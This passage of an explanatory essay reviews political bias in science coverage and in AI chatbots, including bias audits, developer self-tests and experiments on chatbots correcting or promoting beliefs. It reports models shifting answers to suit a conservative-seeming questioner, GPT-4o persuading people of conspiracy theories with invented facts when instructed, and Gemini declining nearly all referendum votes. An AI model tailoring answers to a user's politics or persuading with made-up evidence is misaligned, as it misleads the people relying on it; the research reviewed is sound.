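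Republicans controlled the legislature, and in June 2012 the state senate passed a bill that let officials project sea-level rise only by extending the historical trend in a straight line. After national ridicule, legislators dropped that rule. The final law barred the commission from setting a rate of sea-level rise for its regulations until July 2016 and ordered a new study that had to consider every possibility, including a fall in sea level. Governor Beverly Perdue, a Democrat, let it become law without her signature.

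The law didn't say how far ahead the new study should look, and in 2014 the commission told the scientists to forecast only the next 30 years. Their 2015 report gave central estimates of sea level rise from 2.4 inches at Southport, if the sea kept rising at its existing rate, to 8.1 inches at Duck, if greenhouse gas emissions stayed high. Nobody had retracted the earlier projection of a metre by 2100, but the scientists no longer had to forecast that far ahead.

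A little arithmetic shows why the period matters so much. If a rise speeds up steadily, its total height is

height = present rate × years + ½ × acceleration × years²

If the sea now rises 4.5 millimetres a year, roughly the rate at Duck, the annual rise would have to grow by about 0.15 millimetres each year to total a metre in 90 years.

| | After 30 years | After 90 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rise at a steady rate | 13.5 cm | 40.5 cm |
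| Rise with acceleration | 20.1 cm | 100 cm |
| Difference | 6.6 cm | 59.5 cm |

The effect of acceleration grows with the square of time, so tripling the period makes the difference nine times as large. Over 30 years, a planner could almost ignore the disagreement between the scientists and NC-20.

The commission had a reasonable case for the shorter period, since thirty years is the length of a typical mortgage and longer forecasts are less certain. But bridges, sewers and many houses last longer than that, and the people who approve them also need to know about the later decades.

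Checking the 2015 report for errors wouldn't reveal this kind of softening, since every figure in it could be right. An outsider has to find the instructions the scientists received, see who changed them, and ask whether the new question still suits the decisions that depend on it. It also helps to compare the report with the work of other bodies, such as NOAA, which in December 2012 published scenarios for sea level rise by 2100 that ranged from 8 inches to 6.6 feet. In 2020, a climate report that scientists wrote for a new governor of North Carolina again looked ahead to the end of the century.

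### Adding the other side

Texas also used its purchasing power to add a disclaimer to textbooks. A 1974 rule required biology textbooks to state that evolution is a theory and not a fact (Education Week, 1984). The board repealed it in 1984, after the civil liberties group People for the American Way threatened to sue. The group's director expected publishers everywhere to notice, because Texas was the country's largest textbook buyer and had spent $64 million on textbooks in 1982, according to Education Week.

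Five years later the board required biology textbooks to discuss evolution for the first time, but it also called for other "reliable" theories. Rothman (1989), in *Scientists, Creationists Each Claim Victory in Texas Evolution Vote*, quotes the campaigner Mel Gabler, who expected that "for every argument for it, there will be an argument counter to the theory". Texas Values, a conservative Christian group, made a similar demand in its *Document for Science Action Alert* (2023), which asked for a biology textbook to be "more balanced with multiple theories". Biologists have no rival scientific theory that explains the same evidence.

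Journalists can create false balance even when no one demands it, because quoting both sides is a normal part of the job. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied this in *Balance as Bias* (2004). They classified how 636 articles on global warming presented its cause, using a sample from the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal between 1988 and 2002.

| How the article presented the cause of warming | Share |
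|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and natural causes | 53% |
| Both views, with more emphasis on human causes | 35% |
| Mostly doubt about human causes | 6% |
| Human causes only | 6% |

The science changed over the years these numbers cover. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, said it could not yet clearly separate human influence from natural variation. By 2001 it had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the recent warming. An article that gave both explanations equal space was therefore much easier to defend in 1990 than in 2002. Newspapers have since improved. In 2021 Lucy McAllister and colleagues repeated the study with articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019, and found that about 90% described the human role accurately.

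In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested how false balance affects readers. He used a real survey of economists. Nearly all of them agreed on some questions, for example that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, but they were divided on others. All participants saw how many economists took each position, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side.

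Participants who read the comments thought the economists agreed less on the one-sided questions, and were worse at telling those questions apart from the divided ones, even though they could see the correct numbers. Koehler suggested that readers who see one expert from each side picture two people arguing and forget how many experts agree with each. Few people's identities are closely tied to fuel-economy rules, so false balance can probably mislead readers who have no preferred conclusion. The experiment measured impressions just after reading, so it doesn't show how long the mistake lasts.

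To detect false balance, an outsider needs a measure of expert opinion that is independent of the coverage, such as a survey of specialists or a major scientific assessment. The outsider can then compare that measure with the space each view gets, and ask readers how divided they think the experts are. The check should also cover subjects on which the left dislikes the scientific consensus, such as the safety of genetically modified food.

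The BBC's governing body commissioned a review of the broadcaster's science coverage from the geneticist Steve Jones, who published it in 2011 together with Imperial College London researchers' analysis of BBC broadcasts. Jones thought the coverage was generally very good, but he found that staff sometimes applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and gave too much attention to marginal opinions. His examples included climate change, the MMR vaccine and genetically modified crops.

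The BBC sent staff on training courses, but the problem came back. In August 2017 its main morning radio programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former Conservative chancellor, who wrongly said that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous ten years. The presenter didn't correct him, and in April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ruled that the BBC had broken its accuracy rules. Later that year BBC managers told journalists that impartiality didn't require them to include people who deny climate change, just as a sports report wouldn't need a guest to deny that Manchester United had won 2–0.

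## Whether AI models lean, and how that is measured

Some politicians call chatbots "woke". Researchers can test this claim, and most published tests place the main models left of centre. But the tests measure different things and often rank the same models differently. A model can also score as left-leaning either for a political opinion, such as opposing the death penalty, or for a factual statement, such as a correct description of climate science.

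### Political questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. The Political Compass, a popular online quiz, has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. One is that it is foolish to be proud of the country you were born in. The answers place the model on two scales, one from left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. The method takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it.

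*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek on the Political Compass and two sets of Pew Research Center questions. All six came out left of centre on all three. The researchers compared each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans on the larger Pew set, which has 1,540 questions. A model with no lean would be closer to Democrats on about half the questions. These models were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of them, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 that divide the parties most.

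Critics usually object that a quiz forces a choice that a chatbot wouldn't otherwise make. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models gave different answers when they could reply freely. A forced choice shows which way a model leans when it can't explain its answer, which may matter little to someone who receives a four-paragraph answer covering both sides. The score also depends on who seems to be asking. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested moved right of centre on the most partisan Pew questions when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican.

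Barmettler (2026) tested whether AI models' questionnaire answers predict their positions on real laws in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*. Before Swiss elections, candidates fill in a questionnaire called Smartvote, with questions such as whether the country should have a national minimum wage. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

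Barmettler then gave the leading models the government's official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no on each. The eight models that mostly answered tended to agree most with two parties of the centre and centre-right. They agreed with the centrist party Die Mitte 22 percentage points more than with the Social Democrats, whereas on the questionnaire they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted.

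The referendums also forced a choice, and a stricter one than the questionnaire, which allowed "rather yes" and "rather no". Memory is another problem, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 47 times out of 48, and its training data probably included the results of most of those votes. Still, a lean on general proposals clearly doesn't have to carry over to particular laws. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals at about the same rate, which looks more like caution about change than an ideology.

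### Asking people

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 AI models from eight companies. They showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who said whether each was slanted and in which direction. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans saw the slant as stronger.

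The agreement between the parties suggests that raters weren't only reacting against answers they disliked, as in the hostile media effect. If they had been, Democrats should have complained of a slant to the right. Raters also saw the answers without the models' names, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), so dislike of OpenAI or Elon Musk can't explain their judgements.

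The size of the perceived slant varied a lot between models. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that raters saw OpenAI's o3 as left-leaning on 27 topics and neutral on three, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as neutral on 21, left-leaning on six and right-leaning on three. Musk's company xAI had the second-highest perceived left slant, after OpenAI. Hall writes in the essay *AI's Political Architecture* that when the researchers repeated the exercise with newer models in late summer, xAI's Grok was rated the most left-leaning of all.

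One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw this answer as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and said the states remain divided.

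Such instructions generally worked fairly well. Raters, especially Republicans, saw less left slant in the answers, and they considered them better. Models given these instructions used words like "complex" and "balance" more often. Such language suits a question about the death penalty, but not one about whether vaccines cause autism.

These ratings measure perceived slant, and Hall accepts that people may see a correct answer as slanted or a wrong one as neutral. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by choosing questions whose answers depend on values. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found a similar pattern in other ratings. Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok.

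### Counting arguments

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six models political questions and had a reporter record whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) gives the results, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* names the models.

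| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on conservative principles, so Arya's result suggests that a developer's intentions alone don't determine how a model leans.

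Grok and Gemini behaved very differently, though Schorr calls them both "by far the most balanced" and each had a left-only share 7 points above its right-only share. Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok usually took one side or the other, depending on the subject. On trans rights, Grok gave only the right-leaning position, which The Decoder notes is also Musk's. Someone who asks Grok a single question is therefore likely to get a one-sided answer, even though its left- and right-leaning answers roughly balance over the whole test.

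The test allowed only 30 words per answer, which leaves little room for a second argument. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test under other conditions. The results were similar with the Post's instructions. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 62% of its answers without the word limit, and in 34% without any of the Post's instructions.

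The author then dropped questions where the Post had assigned a party a position that few of its members hold. For example, the Post had counted support for conquering new territory for its resources as the right-leaning answer, though most Republicans reject the idea. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 gave exclusively left-leaning arguments 15.8% of the time, and Claude never did.

GPT-5.5 may still lean left, because a model can mention both sides and favour one. When other AI models graded the same answers for any preference, they found at least a slight leftward one in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. The 30-word answers are also some evidence, since people do read short replies, for instance from Grok on X. But "80% left-leaning" describes GPT-5.5 under one set of instructions, and most people who saw the headline number won't have known that.

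Some researchers measure political lean by a model's word choice rather than its arguments. Rozado, who has tested many models for political lean, compiled 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans do, and 1,000 that Republicans favour, and looked for them in AI-written text. The models' wording was closer to that of Democrats, according to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025). This method can pick up a slant even in an answer that takes no position, such as when a model chooses between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" to describe the same people, but it can't show whether the answer is fair.

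### Tests by the developers

In the test OpenAI published in October 2025, a second model scores answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Emotionally charged questions led to the most biased answers, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than conservative ones.

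The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, as many as 1% of those political responses could be biased.

A month later, Anthropic published its test of paired requests, with Claude as the judge, in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test used thousands of prompts covering hundreds of political stances. Fortune (2025) lists the even-handedness scores: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

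Meta had described Llama 4 differently when it released the model in April 2025. It said that leading models had historically leaned left because of the text available on the internet, and that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers half as often as its predecessor and about as rarely as Grok. Meta had counted refusals and strongly slanted answers on debated subjects, while Anthropic compared answers to paired requests. Both companies' numbers could therefore be right, though each company had chosen a measure on which its own model did well.

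In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects to models rating their own political bias, which he compares to students grading their own exams. If training has slanted a model, it may also stop the model from recognising the slant, and in his team's research, models' ratings of political bias often differed from people's. (Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on other matters.) Even an accurate test might not convince a public that already distrusts the company behind it.

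Anthropic can partly answer the suspicion that its political bias test is rigged in Claude's favor. It published the test for others to run, and two rival models did better than Claude on it. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also describes a check with GPT-5 as the grader. Claude and GPT-5 sometimes graded differently, apparently because Claude gave more weight to whether both answers had comparable substance.

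But using a rival's model as the grader doesn't help if AI graders share the same bias. In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), three models from different companies scored a deliberately balanced answer on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), and their scores averaged 15.5. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A developer who trained a model until such graders scored it zero could end up with one that leans slightly right. OpenAI's and Anthropic's graders check for particular faults and don't place answers on a left–right scale, so they may avoid this error, but only human raters could confirm that.

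### One model, several verdicts

In Khetan and Khetan's own test, a model plays someone whose city has just decided to shelter illegal immigrants, for example, or whose colleagues want to form a union. Over four rounds, it has to weigh conflicting loyalties, name what it won't give up and say what it sacrificed. The results look different again from those of the earlier tests.

| Test | Gemini | Grok | OpenAI's model |
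|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, 2025 | Closest to neutral | Second most left-leaning | Most left-leaning |
| Anthropic's paired requests, 2025 | 97% even-handed | 96% | 89% |
| Washington Post, 2026 | 93% both sides | 27% both sides | 17% both sides |
| Role-play, 2026 (−100 right, 100 left) | 28 | −8 | 29 |
| Swiss referendums, 2026 | Refused nearly all | Voted no on 45 of 48 | Voted with the majority on 47 of 48 |

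The companies released new versions between these tests, which accounts for some of the differences. But Gemini's results make sense even without version changes. It seems neutral when it can set out both sides, but when it has to take a position in a role-play, it leans left about as much as OpenAI's model. Its neutrality is mostly in how it presents its answers. That is probably enough for someone who wants information about a tax proposal, but the lean would matter more if they asked Gemini to make a decision for them.

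Grok's results vary between tests because its answers vary by subject. In the role-play, its scores differed between scenarios much more than most other models' did, and its average of −8 was too close to zero to count as a lean. Testers will find Grok conservative if they ask mainly about trans rights, but may find it liberal if they ask about other subjects. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that a model can be liberal overall and conservative on climate change.

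A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. Barmettler asked each model about the referendums in Switzerland's four national languages. The model from the French company Mistral was consistent across them only half the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4. Results from one country may also not apply in another. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models to advise thousands of invented voters in Japan's election that year. All five recommended the Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. An American test that only distinguishes Democrats from Republicans could not have detected this.

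### When an accurate model looks slanted

Most of these tests treat an equal distance from both sides as the ideal, but on a question of fact, one side may be wrong more often. Suppose a tester collects 100 claims popular on the left, 20 of them false, and 100 popular on the right, 40 of them false. One model is accurate and treats both sides alike, contradicting 90% of the false claims and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. A developer has adjusted another model until it contradicts both sides equally often.

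| | The left's claims | The right's claims |
|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 60 |
| False | 20 | 40 |
| The accurate model contradicts | 22 (18 false, 4 true) | 39 (36 false, 3 true) |
| The adjusted model contradicts | 30 (20 false, 10 true) | 30 (27 false, 3 true) |

The accurate model makes 13 mistakes and the adjusted one makes 26, including the false claims they fail to contradict. Yet someone who counted only contradictions would call the accurate model biased against the right and the adjusted one fair. A better test would compare how often a model gets each side's true and false claims wrong. That requires someone to establish which claims are true, and even fact-checkers often disagree.

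Some evidence suggests that the imbalance is real, at least on X. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) studied Community Notes, where X's users write corrections that appear only if people who usually disagree both rate them as helpful. Users flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. But users choose which posts to examine, so the figure doesn't count all the false claims from each side. A test about genetically modified food or nuclear power might well find more errors on the left.

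Suyash Fulay and colleagues asked in 2024 whether training a model to be truthful is enough to make it lean left. They used reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during post-training so that the chatbot learns which to prefer. They trained the reward models on true and false statements about science and everyday facts, with almost no political content, then had them score pairs of political statements, one from the left and one from the right. The reward models tended to score the left-leaning statement higher, and larger ones did so more. The gap was widest on climate, energy and labour unions, and small or even reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

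The reward models may have learned to associate accuracy with liberal views, for instance because the text they learned from tends to combine careful factual writing with those views. A developer who trains only for accuracy may therefore unintentionally change how a model answers questions of value. This lean doesn't show that left-wing opinions are truer. One of the statements, as Khetan and Khetan quote it, was that LGBTQ people "should have the same rights and protections as any other citizen", which scientific facts alone cannot establish.

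Later work suggests that accuracy explains only part of the lean. Barmettler cites research in which models were near the centre after pretraining and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions. The LessWrong post suggests this may be partly because developers train chatbots to be agreeable and avoid harm, which Americans associate more with the left. Another possible reason is that developers sell the same model around the world. Conservatives in many other countries accept public health insurance, for example, while it is a partisan cause in the United States. The author also thinks that staff in the San Francisco Bay Area may not notice a slant they share. Nobody has measured how much each reason contributes.

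The charge that AI models are slanted is strongest on questions about values. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 gave answers in favor of higher taxes on the wealthy and a single public health insurer, and both it and DeepSeek's model gave arguments against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. A company can't defend a one-sided answer to such questions by saying it is accurate. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's results are good evidence of a real lean because they mostly concern questions like these.

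On climate or vaccines the charge is much weaker, because an answer that moved towards the middle would be less accurate. The Decoder makes this objection to the Post's test, noting that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with the scientific consensus. Tariffs fall in between, because economists have good evidence that they usually raise prices, but whether protecting an industry is worth the cost is partly a question of value. The LessWrong post points out that Republicans used to argue against tariffs. A model that repeated their old arguments word for word would now score as left-leaning.

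A model can also err by staying neutral on a question whose moral answer is plain. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google fixed the answer quickly. Hall cites this case to argue that developers need to test separately whether a model can tell a settled question from an open one.

Hall and his colleagues plan to have people rate answers on subjects where the facts are clear. He told Harrison that people might see bias in a model merely because it sounds like a source that deals only in facts.

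## What people do when a chatbot contradicts them

In the best-known experiments, people often accepted a chatbot's correction. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. Participants then discussed it with a version of GPT-4 that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs resisted evidence because people held them for reasons other than accuracy.

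The researchers had told participants that they would be talking to a neutral AI, so people might have deferred to the AI rather than been persuaded by its arguments. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

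| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Told the AI not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Of the people who at first thought their theory was probably true, 23% ended up thinking it was probably false.

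Many conspiracy theories have little to do with party or faith, so they are an imperfect substitute for identity-linked beliefs. But even among participants who said that most or all of the people close to them shared the theory, belief fell by about 7 points more than in the unrelated conversations. The researchers found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes how other researchers tested the method in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs about both events, compared with a fact sheet or a chat about something else. Some analyses, but not all, found that participants were also less inclined to believe other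 conspiracy theories one to two months later.

Models can also strengthen such beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a model to argue for or against it. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. Participants could not check the model's claims during the conversation, so invented facts worked about as well as real ones. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points but lowered it about as well as before. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories.

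People's willingness to accept a correction suggests that many of them will listen to a chatbot that disagrees with them, at least when nobody has told them it belongs to the other side. It doesn't mean they can tell whether the correction is right.

### Warning people that ChatGPT favours the other party

For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans in the winter of 2025–26 who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that each job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen, and that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers chose the beliefs so that they wouldn't all suit the same party. Each participant discussed one of their own misconceptions with ChatGPT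 over three rounds. The researchers had told the model to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- a blank waiting screen
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased
- a warning that ChatGPT had learned from text that favoured the other party
- a similar warning with added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI

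The facts about Altman were true but selective. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump at the White House.

Participants rated their agreement with the misconception from 0 to 4. Without a warning, agreement fell by an average of 1.20 points. It fell by 0.93 with the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 with the one about Altman, which cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. The general warning that AI can be biased made almost no difference, so people were responding to the claim that the bias was against their own party.

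Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, those who read the warning about Altman were also less likely to give up that belief entirely (22.1%, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no warning).

The warnings worked on both Democrats and Republicans. The effect looked somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate real difference. Republicans who saw no warning were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, perhaps because they had heard so much about "woke AI".

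DiGiuseppe and Robison also looked at what people wrote. Participants who read the warning about Altman, which suggested that the chatbot favoured the other party, wrote more than those who saw no warning. Another AI model compared the conversations in pairs and judged these participants more argumentative. They weren't noticeably more dismissive.

DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits identity-protective reasoning. But people who simply want to get things right may also ask a salesman harder questions once they know he works on commission. The size of the effect doesn't rule out this explanation either, because a modest, reasonable loss of trust could produce the whole result. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a believer who gave the chatbot a 0.70 chance of being reliable went from 0.90 to about 0.75 after it contradicted them. If a warning had first lowered their trust to about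 0.60, they would have gone only to 0.79, a change about 28% smaller.

Some of the six "misconceptions" also contain a value judgement. One was that the federal government should cut its spending when in financial difficulty, as a household must. In their February preprint, DiGiuseppe and Robison give the economists' alternative view that deficits are "a tool to manage the economy, not necessarily a problem". Economists can explain why the household comparison misleads, but how much public debt is acceptable depends partly on what people care about. On such questions, a listener has good reason to consider a speaker's politics.

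### Fact-checking bots with a real lean

In that experiment, ChatGPT had the same instructions in all four groups, and only its reputation differed. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo built two fact-checking bots on GPT-5.1 that had an actual political lean. One searched left-leaning news outlets and had instructions to express left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and principles.

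The researchers never told participants that the bots leaned left or right, but they gave plenty of hints. An introduction listed typical sources, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one bot and Breitbart and Fox News for the other. Blue or red badges marked the sources in each answer. Most participants worked out which way each bot leaned.

In two experiments, 705 Americans rated how far they trusted eight recent political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then asked a bot about each headline and rated their trust in the headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used one of two bots for four headlines and the other for the rest. In the second, 293 people chose one of the bots and used it throughout.

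| Headline | Bot's verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Average change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People followed correct verdicts from either bot. The bot's politics mattered in only one situation, and only in the first experiment. Suppose a conservative asked about a true headline that was good news for Democrats. Confirmation from a bot they considered far left raised their trust in the headline less than confirmation from a bot they considered closer to the middle. This makes some sense, because a far-left bot might be expected to confirm such a headline whether or not it was true.

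He and colleagues found no such penalty for false headlines. When a bot from the other political side told people that a headline was false, their trust in the headline fell about as much as when a politically friendlier bot did, even if the headline suited their own party. Critics of "woke AI" describe a similar situation, in which a left-leaning chatbot tells a conservative that something they would like to believe is untrue.

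People also followed the bots when the bots were wrong. A bot that mistakenly called a true headline false lowered trust by about a point. Mistakes were fairly uncommon, partly because the researchers told both bots to cite professional fact-checkers such as Snopes where they could. The left bot judged 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly, and the right bot 80% to 86%. A commercial chatbot without that instruction might make more mistakes, and these results suggest that many users would believe them.

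### Choosing a bot

When participants in the second experiment could choose a bot, 88.8% of liberals and about three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Liberals and conservatives mostly preferred the bot that shared their politics, even though participants in the first experiment had usually accepted corrections from either.

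The choice was artificial because He and colleagues didn't offer a neutral bot, so a liberal who wanted one still had to pick a side. People may also have been choosing between news outlets they knew rather than political positions. More than a third of conservatives took the left bot, and some could have done so because they dislike Breitbart. On X, where people can tag either Grok or its rival Perplexity, those who ask Grok to check a post are more often Republicans and those who ask Perplexity are more often Democrats, according to research that Wack and Warren summarise.

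Which chatbot people choose may matter more than how much they discount corrections from one with different politics. A conservative will probably believe much of a correction from a left-leaning bot, but may never see it if they only ask a right-leaning one.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

DiGiuseppe and Robison conclude that perceived bias weakens persuasion, while He and colleagues conclude that a bot's politics have only a weak effect. Several differences between the experiments could explain these different conclusions.

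One difference between the studies is how participants learned about the lean. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people just before the conversation that ChatGPT might be biased against their side. The study by He and colleagues let people infer the lean from the sources and wording, and some missed the hints or didn't care. A conservative who sees a link to The Guardian learns something about where an answer came from, but hasn't been told that the answer is biased or that they need to be on their guard.

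The bots in the headline experiments also had an advantage over ChatGPT because they often cited a professional fact-checker as well as partisan outlets. A sceptical user could therefore attribute the verdict to a source other than the bot. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants had only ChatGPT's arguments.

The studies also covered different topics. Someone who believes that immigrants take citizens' jobs may have held that view for years and argued for it with friends. Few people have such a history with a headline they have just read, so they can change their rating without giving up anything. One study also measured agreement with a general claim about the economy, while the other measured trust in a single news item.

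Finally, the studies made different comparisons. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared an accused chatbot with one that nobody had accused. The study by He and colleagues compared a left-wing bot with a right-wing bot and had no neutral one, so it could not show whether openly partisan sources made participants a little warier of both bots.

The two studies' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions, because in both, people mostly accepted what the chatbot told them. After the strongest warning, ChatGPT still had 72% of its usual effect. In the headline experiments, bots that shared a participant's politics raised trust in true headlines slightly more than bots that didn't, though the researchers call that difference negligible. Researchers could find out which of the differences between the studies matters most by attacking one of He and colleagues' bots by name, or by leaving DiGiuseppe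 and Robison's participants to guess ChatGPT's politics from its sources.

### The belief that machines are objective

He and colleagues suggest that the bots' politics mattered so little because people tend to see machines as objective and accurate, a mental shortcut psychologists call the machine heuristic. There is some evidence that people see chatbots this way. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed British adults just after the July 2024 general election and found that 62% of those who had used chatbots for political information considered them politically neutral. These people had chosen to use chatbots, so the public as a whole may have been more suspicious.

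A team led by Louise Lu, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, tested the effect of this belief by giving people arguments against their own position on a policy issue. Everyone read the same text, but some thought a person had written it and others thought an AI had. According to Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025), those who thought an AI had written the arguments were more open to them. They saw the AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. They were also more willing to share the arguments and felt less hostile towards the other side.

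However, other researchers have found that believing a message comes from an AI adds little to its persuasiveness. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, policy messages shifted people's views by almost 10 points out of 100, and telling people that an AI or a human had written the message made no significant difference. Costello and colleagues point to a similar result for conspiracy theories, where people who believed they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as those who believed they were talking to an AI. Another paper considers whether people take correction better from a computer because they don't fear losing face in front of it, but reports the opposite result in its title, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*.

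These findings are compatible if a reputation for objectivity mainly affects whether people are willing to listen. Lu's team measured openness, while most of the others measured how far people's opinions moved after they read the message. Outside an experiment, evidence can change people's minds only if they are willing to listen to it, so a chatbot that loses that reputation could lose more influence than the persuasion experiments suggest.

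Political attacks clearly can damage it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings made people in both parties more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against them, and slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots generally. This doesn't necessarily conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. That experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, and a loss of 28% would have been about 3 points, so it could easily have gone unnoticed. An AI that tries to persuade people is also not necessarily their political opponent.

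Most of the effect doesn't seem to depend on trust in AI. When Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with fairly low trust still moved about 11 points more than people who had talked about something else.

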